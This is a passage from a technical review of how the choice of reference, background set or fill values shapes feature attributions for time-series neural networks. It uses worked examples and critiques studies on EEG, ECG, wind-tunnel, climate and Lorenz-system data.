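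*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives a more realistic example, the Lorenz-63 system. Near the centre of the system's path, a tiny change in x or y decides which of the two lobes the state enters next, so the forecasting network's gradients are largest there, especially for y. Yet x and y get little credit in this region when the reference is the mean state. Using zero in the system's raw coordinates is no better, because x and y are zero at that point too, and it is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits.

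The paper defends this outcome for references at the mean. It argues that a variable near its mean "rightly receives little attribution" because such conditions do little to move the prediction away from the average one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* similarly argues that, for images, the reference stands for missing features, which a method should not mark as important. Both papers are right if the user asks why a forecast differs from the average forecast. But many users will read the map as a guide to what the model relies on, and a score of zero will mislead them. Showing the gradient next to the attribution would help. In the temperature example, the gradient for today is 0.9, and in the Lorenz study, maps of the plain gradient were almost uncorrelated with maps that multiply the gradient by the input.

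Values near the reference, not just those equal to it, get very little credit for their size. If values follow a normal distribution, about 8% of them lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean, so a reference at the mean affects the most common values. *RainPro-8* uses minimum values instead, which means radar readings at their minimum can't get credit. This is fine for explaining why the model expects rain but awkward for explaining why it expects a dry evening.

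For images, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers a reference that avoids the blind spot by setting each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its actual value. The article points out that such a reference contains a lot of information about the original image, since every pixel depends on it. A further difficulty for time series is that temperatures and prices have no fixed range.

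### Three references for one network

Bardhan and colleagues make the broader objection that attribution misses any information the input and the reference share. This can be a whole pattern instead of a single value. The wind-tunnel experiment in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* is the clearest test of this, because it applies three references to the same networks.

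Any reading can be split into the mean of its channel, m, and a deviation from that mean, d:

$$x_{c,t} = m_c + d_{c,t}$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and reference, so each map gives credit only for what its reference lacks.

| Reference | What it contains | Difference that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | nothing from the series | m + d |
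| Channel means subtracted | d | m |
| Channel means only | m | d |

The study computed these maps for windows that the networks had classified correctly, with 200 points along each line. For the 0° network with the all-zero reference, most of the credit goes to three neighbouring sensors at the leading edge. Sensors 15 and 16 have three bursts of mostly positive credit, and sensor 14 has four bursts of mostly negative credit. With the means subtracted, the map shows the same bursts. The study interprets the bursts in both maps as a sign that the network responds to recurring patterns in time and not only to mean levels.

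The bursts in the second map don't show that patterns in time matter more than levels. The reference for that map is the series minus its channel means, so the input and reference differ by the channel mean, m, which is the same at all 150 steps. All the credit in the map is therefore for levels. The bursts can only come from the gradients, so they indicate when the network was most sensitive to a change in level.

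The accuracy figures also support the opposite conclusion. New networks trained on the channel means alone came within about five percentage points of the original networks' accuracy on the full series, while those trained on the series without their means stayed below 50%. The study concludes that the levels carry most of the information about damage and that changes over time are secondary.

The comparison between the new networks is not quite even, because the one trained on means was a small, fully connected network that received 37 numbers after a second round of normalisation, while the other was a convolutional network that received whole series. The study acknowledges that another architecture might extract more from the changes over time. This difference casts less doubt on the high score for the means. The network trained on means scores 0.2 to 8.3 points lower than the one trained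 on full series at 0°, depending on how the runs are divided into training and test sets, but in every division a set of 37 flat lines is enough to identify most of the damage.

At 0°, the original network can use only some of this information. The new network is 36 points more accurate on the channel means, probably because the original had never received a constant signal. Attributions depend only on the original network's output, so the channel-mean reference hides only the evidence that this network can still use in constant signals.

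The study leaves the negative credit at sensor 14 unexplained. The network's output is a probability, so by completeness the credits in a map must sum to between −1 and 1. Yet single channels reach totals of about 2 or −2 with the all-zero reference, so large credits of opposite sign must cancel. The jump detector behaved the same way with a reference of 0, because it subtracts one step from another. The network may compare the pressure at sensor 14 with that at its neighbours, in which case the negative credit would partly reflect where zero lies on the pressure scale.

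These results also depend on the normalisation. The pipeline evidently uses one mean and one standard deviation for all 37 channels of a window. If it normalised each channel separately, every channel mean would be zero, so the channel-mean reference would be identical to the all-zero reference and the network would not receive the differences in level. An analyst who wants to know whether a flat reference is empty can train a small classifier on it, as the study did. This only works when the reference varies from series to series, so the study could not train a network on all-zero inputs, which are all identical.

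### Shrinking a series towards zero

An all-zero reference also limits integrated gradients to blends that are scaled-down copies of x, as Jang and colleagues point out. Halfway along the line from zero to x, every value is half its size, but each peak and rhythm is still in place. The gradients therefore never reflect what happens when one part of the series loses its relation to the rest.

The scaled-down copies can also be off-distribution. If the pipeline z-normalises each series, every training series has a standard deviation of 1, but the copy halfway along the line has a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from the input itself, no series on that line could have appeared in the training data.

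TIMING, the method that Jang and colleagues propose, keeps zero as the target but scales only randomly chosen segments towards it, leaving the rest of the series at its actual values. It averages each cell's attribution score over the draws in which it scaled that cell's segment. On the intensive-care data, this raised the score in their masking test from 0.342 to 0.366, while choosing single points instead of segments gave at most 0.354. The gain varies a lot between data sets. The test score rose from 0.752 to 1.578 on industrial boiler readings but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on freezer power readings.

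In exchange, TIMING loses completeness, since its scores no longer sum to the difference between two outputs. It also still gives a cell with a value of zero a score of zero in every draw, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the cell's value.

### Noise instead of a flat line

A single draw of random noise works poorly as a reference, even though noise seems to avoid both problems by having neither a constant level nor a rhythm. In the temperature example, today gets an attribution of −0.9 if the noise sets today's reference value to 1, but 0.9 if it sets that value to −1. The noise can also land close to an actual value by chance, and that value then gets almost no credit.

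*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends averaging over many draws. For a linear model, positive and negative draws cancel, so today's average credit returns to zero and the original blind spot is back. Averaging makes a difference only when the model is nonlinear. For example, if a model measures a signal's energy by summing the squared values, a quiet step at zero gets no credit relative to a line of zeros, but it gets −1 on average relative to noise with a standard deviation of 1. The negative credit correctly reflects that the step is quieter than the noise.

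For images, Goh and colleagues found that averaging over noise references gave somewhat cleaner and more sensitive maps. They still judged the explanations no more meaningful than those from a zero reference, because noise and zero inputs are both outliers.

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) compare zeros and noise as references for brain recordings. Their network distinguishes 70 patients with major depression from 70 healthy adults, using two-second segments with 19 channels and 400 time steps. It classifies 91.4% of people correctly. They ran integrated gradients with an all-zero reference and with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of the training data. Then they averaged the absolute attributions over time, people and repeated training runs to get one importance score per channel.

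Šarčević and Frid report that the channel rankings agreed closely. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists are ordered, was "consistently high", and the sets of top-ranked channels changed little. However, their description of the experiment is inconsistent. The methods section compares zeros with Gaussian noise, while the results section compares a global zero signal with "subject-specific local baselines", which sounds like a different reference for each person.

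Even if the comparison was between zeros and noise, close agreement is roughly what one should expect. The pipeline standardises each channel, so the EEG values and the noise both have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The difference between two such independent signals has a standard deviation of √2. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, switching from zeros to noise would therefore multiply the average absolute attribution of every channel by about 1.4 and leave the ranking unchanged. A real network is not linear, so the result still carries some information, but a ranking of channel averages is one of the results least likely to reveal a bad reference. Šarčević and Frid also examined how attribution was distributed over time within a segment and found no consistent patterns, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of reference affects timing.

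The noise keeps the mean and variance of EEG but not its frequencies, although they describe it as keeping the general statistical properties of EEG while breaking up its structure in time. The recordings contain 200 samples per second and have passed through a filter that keeps 0.1 to 40 Hz. Noise drawn independently at each step spreads its power evenly up to 100 Hz, so about 60% of its power lies above 40 Hz, where the filtered recordings have almost none. Such noise is probably at least as different from the network's training data as a flat line is.

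A larger disagreement in the same study may be related to the reference. DeepSHAP ranked the channels quite differently from the other four methods, with Kendall's tau between 0.36 and 0.44. Šarčević and Frid attribute this gap to DeepSHAP's Shapley-based approach. However, they also gave DeepSHAP a background set of 40 randomly chosen training segments, while integrated gradients and occlusion compared the recordings with artificial signals, so either the method or the reference could be responsible.

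## Real series as the reference: averages over data and chosen comparison states

Šarčević and Frid gave DeepSHAP 40 training segments as a background set, a collection of real series that replaces a single reference. The individual series don't have to be meaningless. An ordinary heartbeat contains a lot of information, but an analyst who compares a patient's heartbeat with hundreds of ordinary ones and averages the results can hope that the peculiarities of each recording cancel. Other researchers no longer look for a meaningless reference and pick one real state, such as a heart at rest, because they want to compare with it.

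### Averaging over a background set

Expected gradients extends integrated gradients in this way. It averages over the series x′ in the background set B as well as over the positions α on the line:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim B,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i = f(x) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim B}\big[f(x')\big]$$

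A program draws a background series and a position on the line at random, computes one gradient, and repeats. Because every draw can use a new reference, 200 draws take about as much computation as integrated gradients with one reference and 200 points. The sum property holds only approximately with a finite number of draws. GradientSHAP, a closely related method in several software libraries, also adds a little noise to x before each draw. An analyst can similarly compute Baseline Shapley values against each background series and average them.

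TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for recurrent networks from 2021, treats each time step as an event and replaces a removed event with the average event, a row that holds the training mean of every variable. If it removes every event, the model receives a flat line in each channel. TimeSHAP therefore averages the data before computing an explanation, whereas expected gradients computes explanations first and then averages them. For a linear model the order makes no difference, because the credit of each cell is its weight times its difference from the reference. For other models the order can change the explanation a great deal.

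### Squaring the jump

The jump detector shows this if it squares the jump, so that it responds equally to rises and falls:

$$f(x) = (x_3 - x_2)^2$$

For the series (2, 2, 6, 2) the output is now 16. Suppose steps 2 and 3 in the background data are each 0 or 4, equally often and independently, which gives four possible references. Along the line from a reference to the input, the jump changes steadily from its reference value, d′, to 4. The average gradient is therefore d′ + 4 for step 3 and −(d′ + 4) for step 2. Multiplying each gradient by that step's change from reference to input gives its credit. Baseline Shapley values are the same for this model.

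| Reference values at steps 2 and 3 | Output at the reference | Credit to step 2 | Credit to step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −8 | 24 | 16 |
| 0, 4 | 16 | −16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Average over the four | 8 | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| Flat line at 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The flat line at 2 is the average of the four references, but it gives a different explanation. It gives step 2 no credit because step 2 has exactly the mean value, while the background set gives it −4 because variation at step 2 makes large jumps more likely. With step 3 at its actual value of 6, a random value at step 2 produces an output of 36 or 4, or 20 on average. Fixing step 2 at 2 lowers this to 16. The credit of −4 correctly reflects that step 2 is closer to its mean than usual, but someone who wants to know why the detector fired may find it strange for an unremarkable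 value to get negative credit.

This result also depends on the assumption of independence. If steps 2 and 3 always had the same value in the background data, only the references (0, 0) and (4, 4) would remain, and the average credits would be 0 and 16, as for the flat line. The −4 comes entirely from references that themselves contain jumps. Neighbouring readings in real series are usually similar, so the credits can depend on whether a program draws whole recordings from the background set or fills each cell from a different one, which creates jumps that no sensor recorded.

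### Keeping only the references with a neutral output

Two of the four references have an output of 0 and the other two have an output of 16, so averaging over them measures credit from 8, an output that none of them has. Hentschel (2026) argues against background sets like this one in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*.

His argument begins with the question he takes to be standard, which is why a model produced this output and not its average output, f₀ = E[f(X)]. The mean of the data is a poor reference for that question, because in a nonlinear model the output for the mean input generally differs from the mean output. In the example these are 0 and 8. A random sample of the data has the right output on average, but it may get there by mixing series with very high and very low outputs. Hentschel therefore keeps only real series that the model itself treats as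 neutral:

$$Q_N = P\big(X \mid f(X) = f_0\big)$$

To build this set, his software computes the gap f(xᵢ) − f₀ for every training series and sorts the series by gap. It starts with a window containing a fixed number of series with the smallest gaps, then slides the window along the sorted list until the average gap is as close to zero as possible. Nothing in the procedure is random, so two analysts with the same model and data get the same background set. The EEG study used 40 randomly chosen segments, so a second run could give different explanations of the same recording.

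Hentschel's proposal combines two earlier ones. By his account, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues placed a single artificial reference on a classifier's decision boundary in 2021, and Albini, Long and colleagues generated a set of references near the boundary a year later. Both methods require inputs that may not resemble any real data. Hentschel's method doesn't generate inputs. It uses the average output by default but allows a decision threshold instead.

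In the squared-jump model, a neutral reference must have an output of 8, which means a jump of about 2.83, up or down. If the reference has values of 2 and 4.83 at steps 2 and 3, those steps get credits of 0 and 8. If the values are 4.83 and 2, the credits are about 3.3 and 4.7. Both pairs sum to 8, so a neutral output fixes the total credit but not how it is divided between the steps, and a stable answer requires averaging over many neutral series. Another drawback is that a neutral reference for this detector contains a fairly large jump, while the flat lines that most people would call empty have an output of 0 and are excluded.

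Hentschel acknowledges that mixtures of the explained series and the reference may be neither neutral nor realistic. His method controls only the starting point, where every cell comes from the reference. Conditioning the fill values on the rest of the series addresses the mixtures.

Confident classifiers may cause more trouble in practice. A good defibrillator classifier scores most recordings near one extreme or the other, so few have a neutral score, and those that do are probably noisy or borderline. When neutral observations are scarce, Hentschel would widen the window. He recommends reporting the average output of the resulting set and the number of references. But the outputs of the four references in the table average exactly 8, a perfect result, even though none of them is neutral. Reporting the spread of their outputs as well would show this. His examples are an artificial regression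 problem and handwritten digits, so how well the method works for time series is an open question.

### How much explanations change with the background set

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim, 2026) tests how sensitive several Shapley methods are to the background set. Its proposed method groups variables that depend on each other, cuts each group's time axis where the data's behavior changes, and computes one Shapley value for each resulting block of cells. For ten-second ECGs with 12 leads, this reduces 12,000 cells to about 32 blocks. When the method masks a block, it fills in each variable's mean over the background set, so like TimeSHAP it averages the data before computing attributions.

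Kim took one test series from each of four data sets (phone movements, transformer readings, ECGs and the S&P 500) and explained it ten times, changing only the background set. He compared the attribution maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern. GroupSegment-SHAP's maps changed least. WindowSHAP and TSHAP, which score time windows, were also consistently stable, while the stability of TimeSHAP and SequenceSHAP depended on the data set. KernelSHAP, which scores every cell separately, was the most sensitive to the background set.

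The test shows that the choice of explanation method affects stability, but it is a weak test of how much the reference matters. The background sets all come from the same data and affect the explanations only through the variable means. Kim's main settings use up to 3,000 training series. A mean over 3,000 independent values typically varies by about 2% of a standard deviation between samples, so if the ten sets were that large, the fill values hardly changed. If a method's map still changed a lot, the cause is probably something else, such as using far fewer model runs than there are cells to score.

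Cosine similarity also favours coarse explanations. Kim spreads each block's credit evenly over its cells before comparing maps. A method that treated the whole series as one block would therefore always produce a uniform map, and any two of its maps would have a similarity of 1 if their total credit had the same sign. The measure ignores magnitude too, so two maps would still have a similarity of 1 if a change of background doubled every credit.

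In a separate test on the transformer readings, Kim replaced the means with zeros or noise. The score in a deletion test, which masks the highest-ranked cells first and tracks the rise in prediction error, fell by 4.0% and 4.8%. This suggests that the ranking remained useful with other fill values, but the maps may still have differed, since two different rankings can do equally well in such a test. None of these experiments swaps one population for another, such as healthy volunteers for intensive-care patients, though that would probably cause the largest changes.

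### A resting heartbeat as the reference

Changing the reference population changes what the explanation is about, and some researchers do this on purpose. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looks for medically meaningful references. Getnet and colleagues use a sitting person's ECG as the reference to explain how a network recognises physical activities. The network receives three ECG leads, recorded wirelessly at 512 samples per second from 54 people as they sat, stood, walked, climbed up and down stairs, skipped and ran.

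A small example shows why Getnet and colleagues shift this reference to line up with each recording. Suppose one cycle has four samples. During exercise the recording is (0, 5, 0, 2), where 5 is the main spike and 2 is the T wave. The resting recording has the same spike and a T wave of 1, but it starts one sample later in the cycle, so it is (5, 0, 1, 0). The only physical change from rest to exercise is that the T wave grows by 1.

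| Resting reference | Exercise recording minus reference | Blend halfway along the line |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: (5, 0, 1, 0) | (−5, 5, −1, 2) | (2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1) |
| Shifted by one step: (0, 5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 5, 0, 1.5) |

Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the differences in the middle column. Without the shift, the largest differences are at the spikes, so they may get a lot of credit even though the spikes themselves did not change. Halfway along the line, the unshifted blend has two spikes of half the normal height, which no heart produces, while the shifted blend still looks like a heartbeat.

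Getnet and colleagues align the two recordings by circular cross-correlation. They multiply the explained recording t by a shifted copy of the resting recording b, sample by sample, and add up the products:

$$C(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} t_j\, b_{j-p}$$

Here p is the shift, N is the number of samples in the recording, and b repeats every P samples. P is the length of one resting heartbeat, which they estimate from the average interval between spikes. They try every shift from 0 to P − 1 and keep the one for which C(p) is furthest from zero. Restricting the search to one heartbeat saves computation. In the small example, the four possible shifts give sums of 0, 27, 0 and 15, and the shift that gives 27 lines up both waves.

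They then divided the interval between successive spikes into four equal parts and summed the credit in each. The second and third parts, which roughly contain the T wave and the P wave, almost always got more credit than the first and fourth, which contain the spike. This pattern held across the activities, and Getnet and colleagues find it plausible because during exertion the P wave tends to disappear and the T wave tends to grow taller and broader, while the spike hardly changes.

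That may well be right, but the alignment also tends to produce this result. The spike is by far the tallest part of a heartbeat, so it dominates the sum, and the best shift usually puts one spike on top of another. The input and the reference then differ little at the spike, so it gets little credit even if the network relies on it. The gradients alone, or a comparison with an unshifted or all-zero reference, would help to separate the two explanations, but Getnet and colleagues report neither.

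Running is an informative case because a shift changes the phase of a heartbeat but not its tempo. If someone's pulse is 60 at rest and 150 while running, a resting beat lasts 512 samples and a running beat about 205, so a shift can align one pair of spikes but leaves most of the others misaligned. A runner's spikes should therefore differ a lot from the reference. If they still get little credit, the network is probably insensitive to them, as Getnet and colleagues believe. The high credit for the P and T waves is harder to interpret because some of the resting spikes fall on those quieter parts of the running beats and create large differences there. A faster pulse is evidence of running, but a map like this may show it in the wrong place.

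It also matters whose resting heartbeat serves as the reference. Suppose a patient has an inverted T wave both at rest and during exercise, and a classifier labels the exercise ECG abnormal. With the patient's own resting ECG as the reference, the inverted wave gets almost no credit, because both recordings contain it. With a healthy person's resting ECG, it may get most of the credit. A doctor should therefore use the patient's own recording to see what exercise changed and a healthy person's to see what is wrong with the heart.

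### The reference as part of the question

*Carefully choose the baseline*, which Mamalakis and colleagues posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, develops this idea for climate data. Hentschel points out that Merrick and Taly made a similar observation about Shapley values in 2020. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures, and explained its prediction for 2022 using three references. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* summarises the results.

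| Reference | What the explanation accounts for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | Why the prediction is 15.4 °C and not 0 °C | Broad credit across the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | Why 2022 is warmer than the pre-industrial period | Credit to land and midlatitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why 2022 is 0.3 °C cooler than 2025 | Small credits, with no El Niño pattern |

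The map for 0 °C reflects the strong sunlight and the greenhouse effect that keep the Earth far above freezing. This is correct physics, but a reader interested in global warming would learn little from it. The third map is useful for a narrower purpose. It shows no El Niño pattern, which is consistent with a network that treats El Niño as natural variability and attributes the difference between the years to outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

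*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reproduces the effect in the Lorenz system, which is simple enough to plot. Its network receives the system's three variables and forecasts them 0.25 time units ahead. The paper maps importance using two different references and considers neither map wrong. When the reference is the mean state, the credits explain the difference from the forecast for average conditions, and importance is roughly similar in the two lobes. When the reference is an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, the credits explain the difference from the forecast for that state, and importance grows towards the right lobe.

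The growth comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which increases with distance from the left lobe. The gradients may add to it, because a straight line from one lobe to the other passes through the central region, where the network is most sensitive. Even when both endpoints are realistic, the line can pass through states that the system never visits.

A third map in the study uses Shapley values with a local background set, which contains only real states within a fixed distance of the explained state. It resembles the map of plain gradients, with high importance for x and y near the centre. The local set removes the blind spot that a reference at the mean has there, because its members lie slightly to either side of the explained state and the network's output changes strongly with such small differences. The map shows how the forecast depends on small, realistic changes to current conditions,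 which is probably what a forecaster near a tipping point wants to know.

For operational forecasts, the study suggests other references, including the climatological mean for the day of the year, an earlier forecast, and another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). Forecasters already compare all of these states.

### Choosing a reference that gives the desired answer

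If every reference is legitimate for some question, a user can look for the question with the most convenient answer. A simple forecast of electricity demand shows how easy this is. Let

$$f = 3c + y$$

where c is the number of degrees by which tomorrow's temperature will fall below a heating threshold and y is yesterday's demand. With c = 10 and y = 50, the forecast is 80. The operator can compare it with two real days.

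| Reference day | Output at the reference | Credit to the cold | Credit to yesterday's demand | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Monday (c = 10, y = 40) | 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Same date last year (c = 5, y = 50) | 65 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

An operator can choose the comparison with last year to blame the weather, or the comparison with Monday to blame demand, and either explanation would be accurate. Requiring a real series as the reference excludes absurd choices, such as the flat line at 50 in the jump example, but an archive with thousands of recordings will usually contain one that gives the desired explanation. A background set makes the selection harder to notice, because the choice of patients or years may appear only in a methods section.

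The objection is sound, but it also applies to artificial references. In the original jump detector, moving a flat line from zero to the mean changed the sign of a credit, without any search through an archive. Few readers would know what to object to in an unexplained line of zeros in normalised data, but with a named day or a resting ECG they at least know what the comparison is. They can see, for example, that "last Monday" was just as cold and ask for another reference.

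Once the reference is fixed, the attribution has a definite answer, which can sometimes be checked. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* does this for the Lorenz system, whose equations are known, by putting their exact derivatives in place of the network's gradients and applying the same formulas. The size of the credits correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical calculation of the matching kind, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the study compared methods with a calculation of a different kind. This check is not available for heartbeats or share prices, which have no such equations, and a mismatch can also mean that the network has learned the physics badly.

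The study recommends choosing a reference that fits the user's question and reporting it with every attribution. The electricity operator could do the reporting and still pick the more convenient of the two days. Fixing the reference before anyone sees the explanations would do more to prevent this, especially in a system that produces explanations routinely. Hentschel's rule partly addresses the problem because it doesn't let the user handpick individual references. The user still decides which data to draw from, how many references to keep, and whether "neutral" means the average output or a decision threshold.

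Committing to a question in advance doesn't help someone who has no particular comparison in mind. An auditor might want to know whether the electricity model uses temperature at all. If they looked only at the comparison with last Monday, which was equally cold, they could wrongly conclude that it doesn't. The gradient with respect to c is 3 for every reference, which shows that the model does use temperature. In a nonlinear model the gradient varies between inputs, so the auditor would have to compute it for many series or use several references that differ from the explained series in temperature.

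## Replacement values that are generated or learned

Even when the reference is a real series, the model's inputs may be unrealistic, because a Shapley method mixes the reference with the explained series. For electricity demand, the mixture can be a heatwave that follows a midwinter peak. A linear formula can still give a reasonable output for such a day, but a neural network has not been trained on one, so its output may depend on chance details of its training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about images in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. Many filled-in images look unnatural, so a method may query the model in regions "that it never learned to handle".

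Some researchers conclude that a replacement value should above all be plausible, meaning that it could have occurred given the rest of the series. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) explained a network trained on artificial series with linear trends. Methods that ignored the trend when drawing replacement values gave the network unlikely inputs, and their explanations were noisy.

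### Fill values from a forecast

FIT, a method from Tonekaboni and colleagues, explains models that update their prediction at each new time step. A second network, the generator, learns to predict the next step from the past. It predicts a joint normal distribution over all channels, including their correlations, so knowing one channel narrows the range of likely values for the others. For example, it might predict a mean heart rate of 80 and a mean blood pressure of 120, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a correlation of −0.6. If the heart rate turns out to be 100, the generator draws blood pressures from a normal distribution with a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 8.

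Occlusion would replace the reading under study. FIT keeps that reading and replaces the others at the same time step. Its score for a set S of channels at time t is

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t \mid S}\big)$$

Here p_t is the model's prediction from all readings up to time t, and p_{t−1} is its prediction one step earlier. For p_{t|S}, the channels in S keep their actual values at time t, the generator fills in the other channels, and FIT averages the predictions over several draws. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they differ more. The first term measures how far the prediction shifted, and the second measures how much of that shift the channels in S do not explain.

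Take a patient whose predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 50% when three new readings arrive. The total shift is 0.51.

| Reading kept | Risk with the other two filled in | Unexplained shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 40% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Blood pressure | 10% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Temperature | 5% | 0.83 | −0.32 |

The heart rate accounts for nearly the whole rise. The temperature gets a negative score because, on its own, it would have moved the prediction in the wrong direction. In a series with one channel, there is nothing else to fill in at time t, so the second term is always zero. The score is then the size of the shift, and the generator does not affect it.

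FIT credits a reading only for its effect on the prediction at the same time step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, removed this restriction with WinIT, whose generator forecasts several steps of one channel. To find out what the reading at step a contributed to the prediction at step b, WinIT removes the channel twice, first from a to b and then from a + 1 to b:

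$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b)$$

Each i is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when generated values replace the removed ones. The final score averages I(a, b) over the predictions in a window, which is ten steps long in the main tests. Leung and colleagues tested WinIT and FIT on artificial data in which a spike changes the correct label two steps later. WinIT ranked the spike first almost every time, while FIT ranked it 168th on average.

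Even these fill values are not always plausible. WinIT's generator uses only the past, and the other channels keep their actual values during the window. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in that time, the model may receive the collapse alongside a generated heart rate that stays steady. FIT regenerates only a single step, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that a generator covering several steps would be better for gradual changes such as trends.

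### Learning the fill values together with the mask

In a second group of methods, an optimiser searches for the important cells. Dynamask (2021) learns a mask M, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that states how much of each cell to keep. The altered series has the general form

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot u$$

where ⊙ multiplies two tables cell by cell and u contains the fill values. Extremal masks, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, learn u as well as M. ContraLSP (2024) also learns both. It keeps the mask sparse and uses contrastive learning, which trains on similarities and differences between examples, to limit the shift away from the data.

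With a learned u, nobody has to pick a reference. But the fill values are then trained on the same objective as the mask, which depends on how they affect the model's output, so training can produce values that exploit a quirk of the network. Jang and colleagues also found a bias in extremal masks and ContraLSP, which tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction. This is unsurprising if a mask only has to preserve the prediction, because it can then drop such points without penalty.

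TimeX (2023) trained a surrogate, a more interpretable model that imitates the original one. The surrogate can learn to handle masked series, but the explanation then depends on how well the surrogate imitates the original. TimeX++ (2024) dropped the surrogate and went back to querying the original model. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extended TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how a series would have to change for the model to predict another class.

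For attribution, the current version works as follows. An extractor network gives each cell a probability of being kept, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. The masked cells first receive values b sampled from the data distribution, which gives a provisional series:

$$\tilde{x}^{r} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot b$$

A generator network then takes the original series and the mask and produces a complete new series x̃, which goes to the explained model. Training minimises

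$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha L_{\text{mask}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{dist}} + L_{\text{ref}})$$

The label term rewards x̃ for getting the same prediction as x. The mask term discourages fragmented masks and, at its default setting, pulls every cell towards a 50% chance of being kept. The distribution term keeps generated series statistically close to a target distribution, which is the original data in the theory but the provisional series in the implementation's formula. The last term is the mean squared difference between x̃ and x̃ʳ.

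This design weakens the link between the mask and the model's input. The generator receives the masked values as part of x, so it could pass on some of their information, and it may also alter the cells that the mask keeps. The last term limits both effects, but because b is random, a generator that minimised only this term would fill every masked cell with the average of b, much like an ordinary mean fill.

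Zheng and colleagues measured how far series with different replacement values are from the original data. For four artificial data sets, the table gives the KL divergence, then the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Lower values of both mean the series are closer to the original data.

| Data set | Zeros | Mean | Sampled values | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.144 / 0.077 | 0.147 / 0.078 | 0.289 / 0.024 | 0.096 / 0.016 |
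| SeqComb-UV | 0.399 / 0.167 | 0.325 / 0.111 | 0.498 / 0.009 | 0.060 / 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.739 / 0.248 | 0.455 / 0.074 | 0.721 / 0.026 | 0.038 / 0.014 |
| LowVar | 0.597 / 0.105 | 0.571 / 0.095 | 0.976 / 0.104 | 0.538 / 0.073 |

TimeX++ is closest to the data in seven of the eight comparisons, though on LowVar it is only slightly closer than the mean. On SeqComb-UV, sampled values are the furthest from the data by KL divergence but the closest by MMD, so "off-distribution" is evidently not a single property that one number can measure. Neither measure shows whether the explained model's output on these series can be trusted.

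Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether plausibility matters most. They removed one training term at a time and compared the explanations with the known important points, using AUPRC, where 1 is perfect. Without the distribution term, the score fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes, from 0.759 to 0.748 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.660 to 0.642 on ECGs. Without a term that appears to be the squared difference from the provisional series, it fell to 0.194, 0.069 and 0.152 on the same datasets. Keeping the generated series close to the data helped a little, but the explanations were much worse when the series was not tied to the actual values in the kept cells.

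### TIMING: some segments stay real

TIMING, the version of integrated gradients that leaves random segments of a series unscaled, needs no second network. Let M be 1 for these kept cells and 0 for the others. At position α, the model receives

$$z(\alpha; M) = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \alpha x$$

For a fixed mask, this is ordinary integrated gradients from the reference M ⊙ x. TIMING draws many masks and averages each cell's result over the masks that did not keep it:

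$$\mathrm{TIMING}_i = x_i\; \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(z(\alpha; M)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_i = 0\right]$$

Done literally, 100 masks with 50 positions each would take 5,000 gradients. Jang and colleagues avoid this by exchanging the average over masks and the integral over α, which is legitimate if the gradients are bounded. A program can then draw a single new mask at each position:

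1. Multiply the whole series by α.
2. Draw n random segments, each within one channel, and restore their actual values.
3. Compute one gradient and discard its entries for the restored cells.
4. Move to the next α and repeat.
5. Average the remaining gradients of each cell and multiply by the cell's value.

For intensive-care data with 48 hours and 32 channels, the default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. By a rough calculation, this keeps about 60% of the table at its actual values at each position. The average in the last step has to count the positions at which a cell was scaled. The published pseudocode instead subtracts one for every kept segment that covers the cell, so overlapping segments count twice. This is presumably a mistake.

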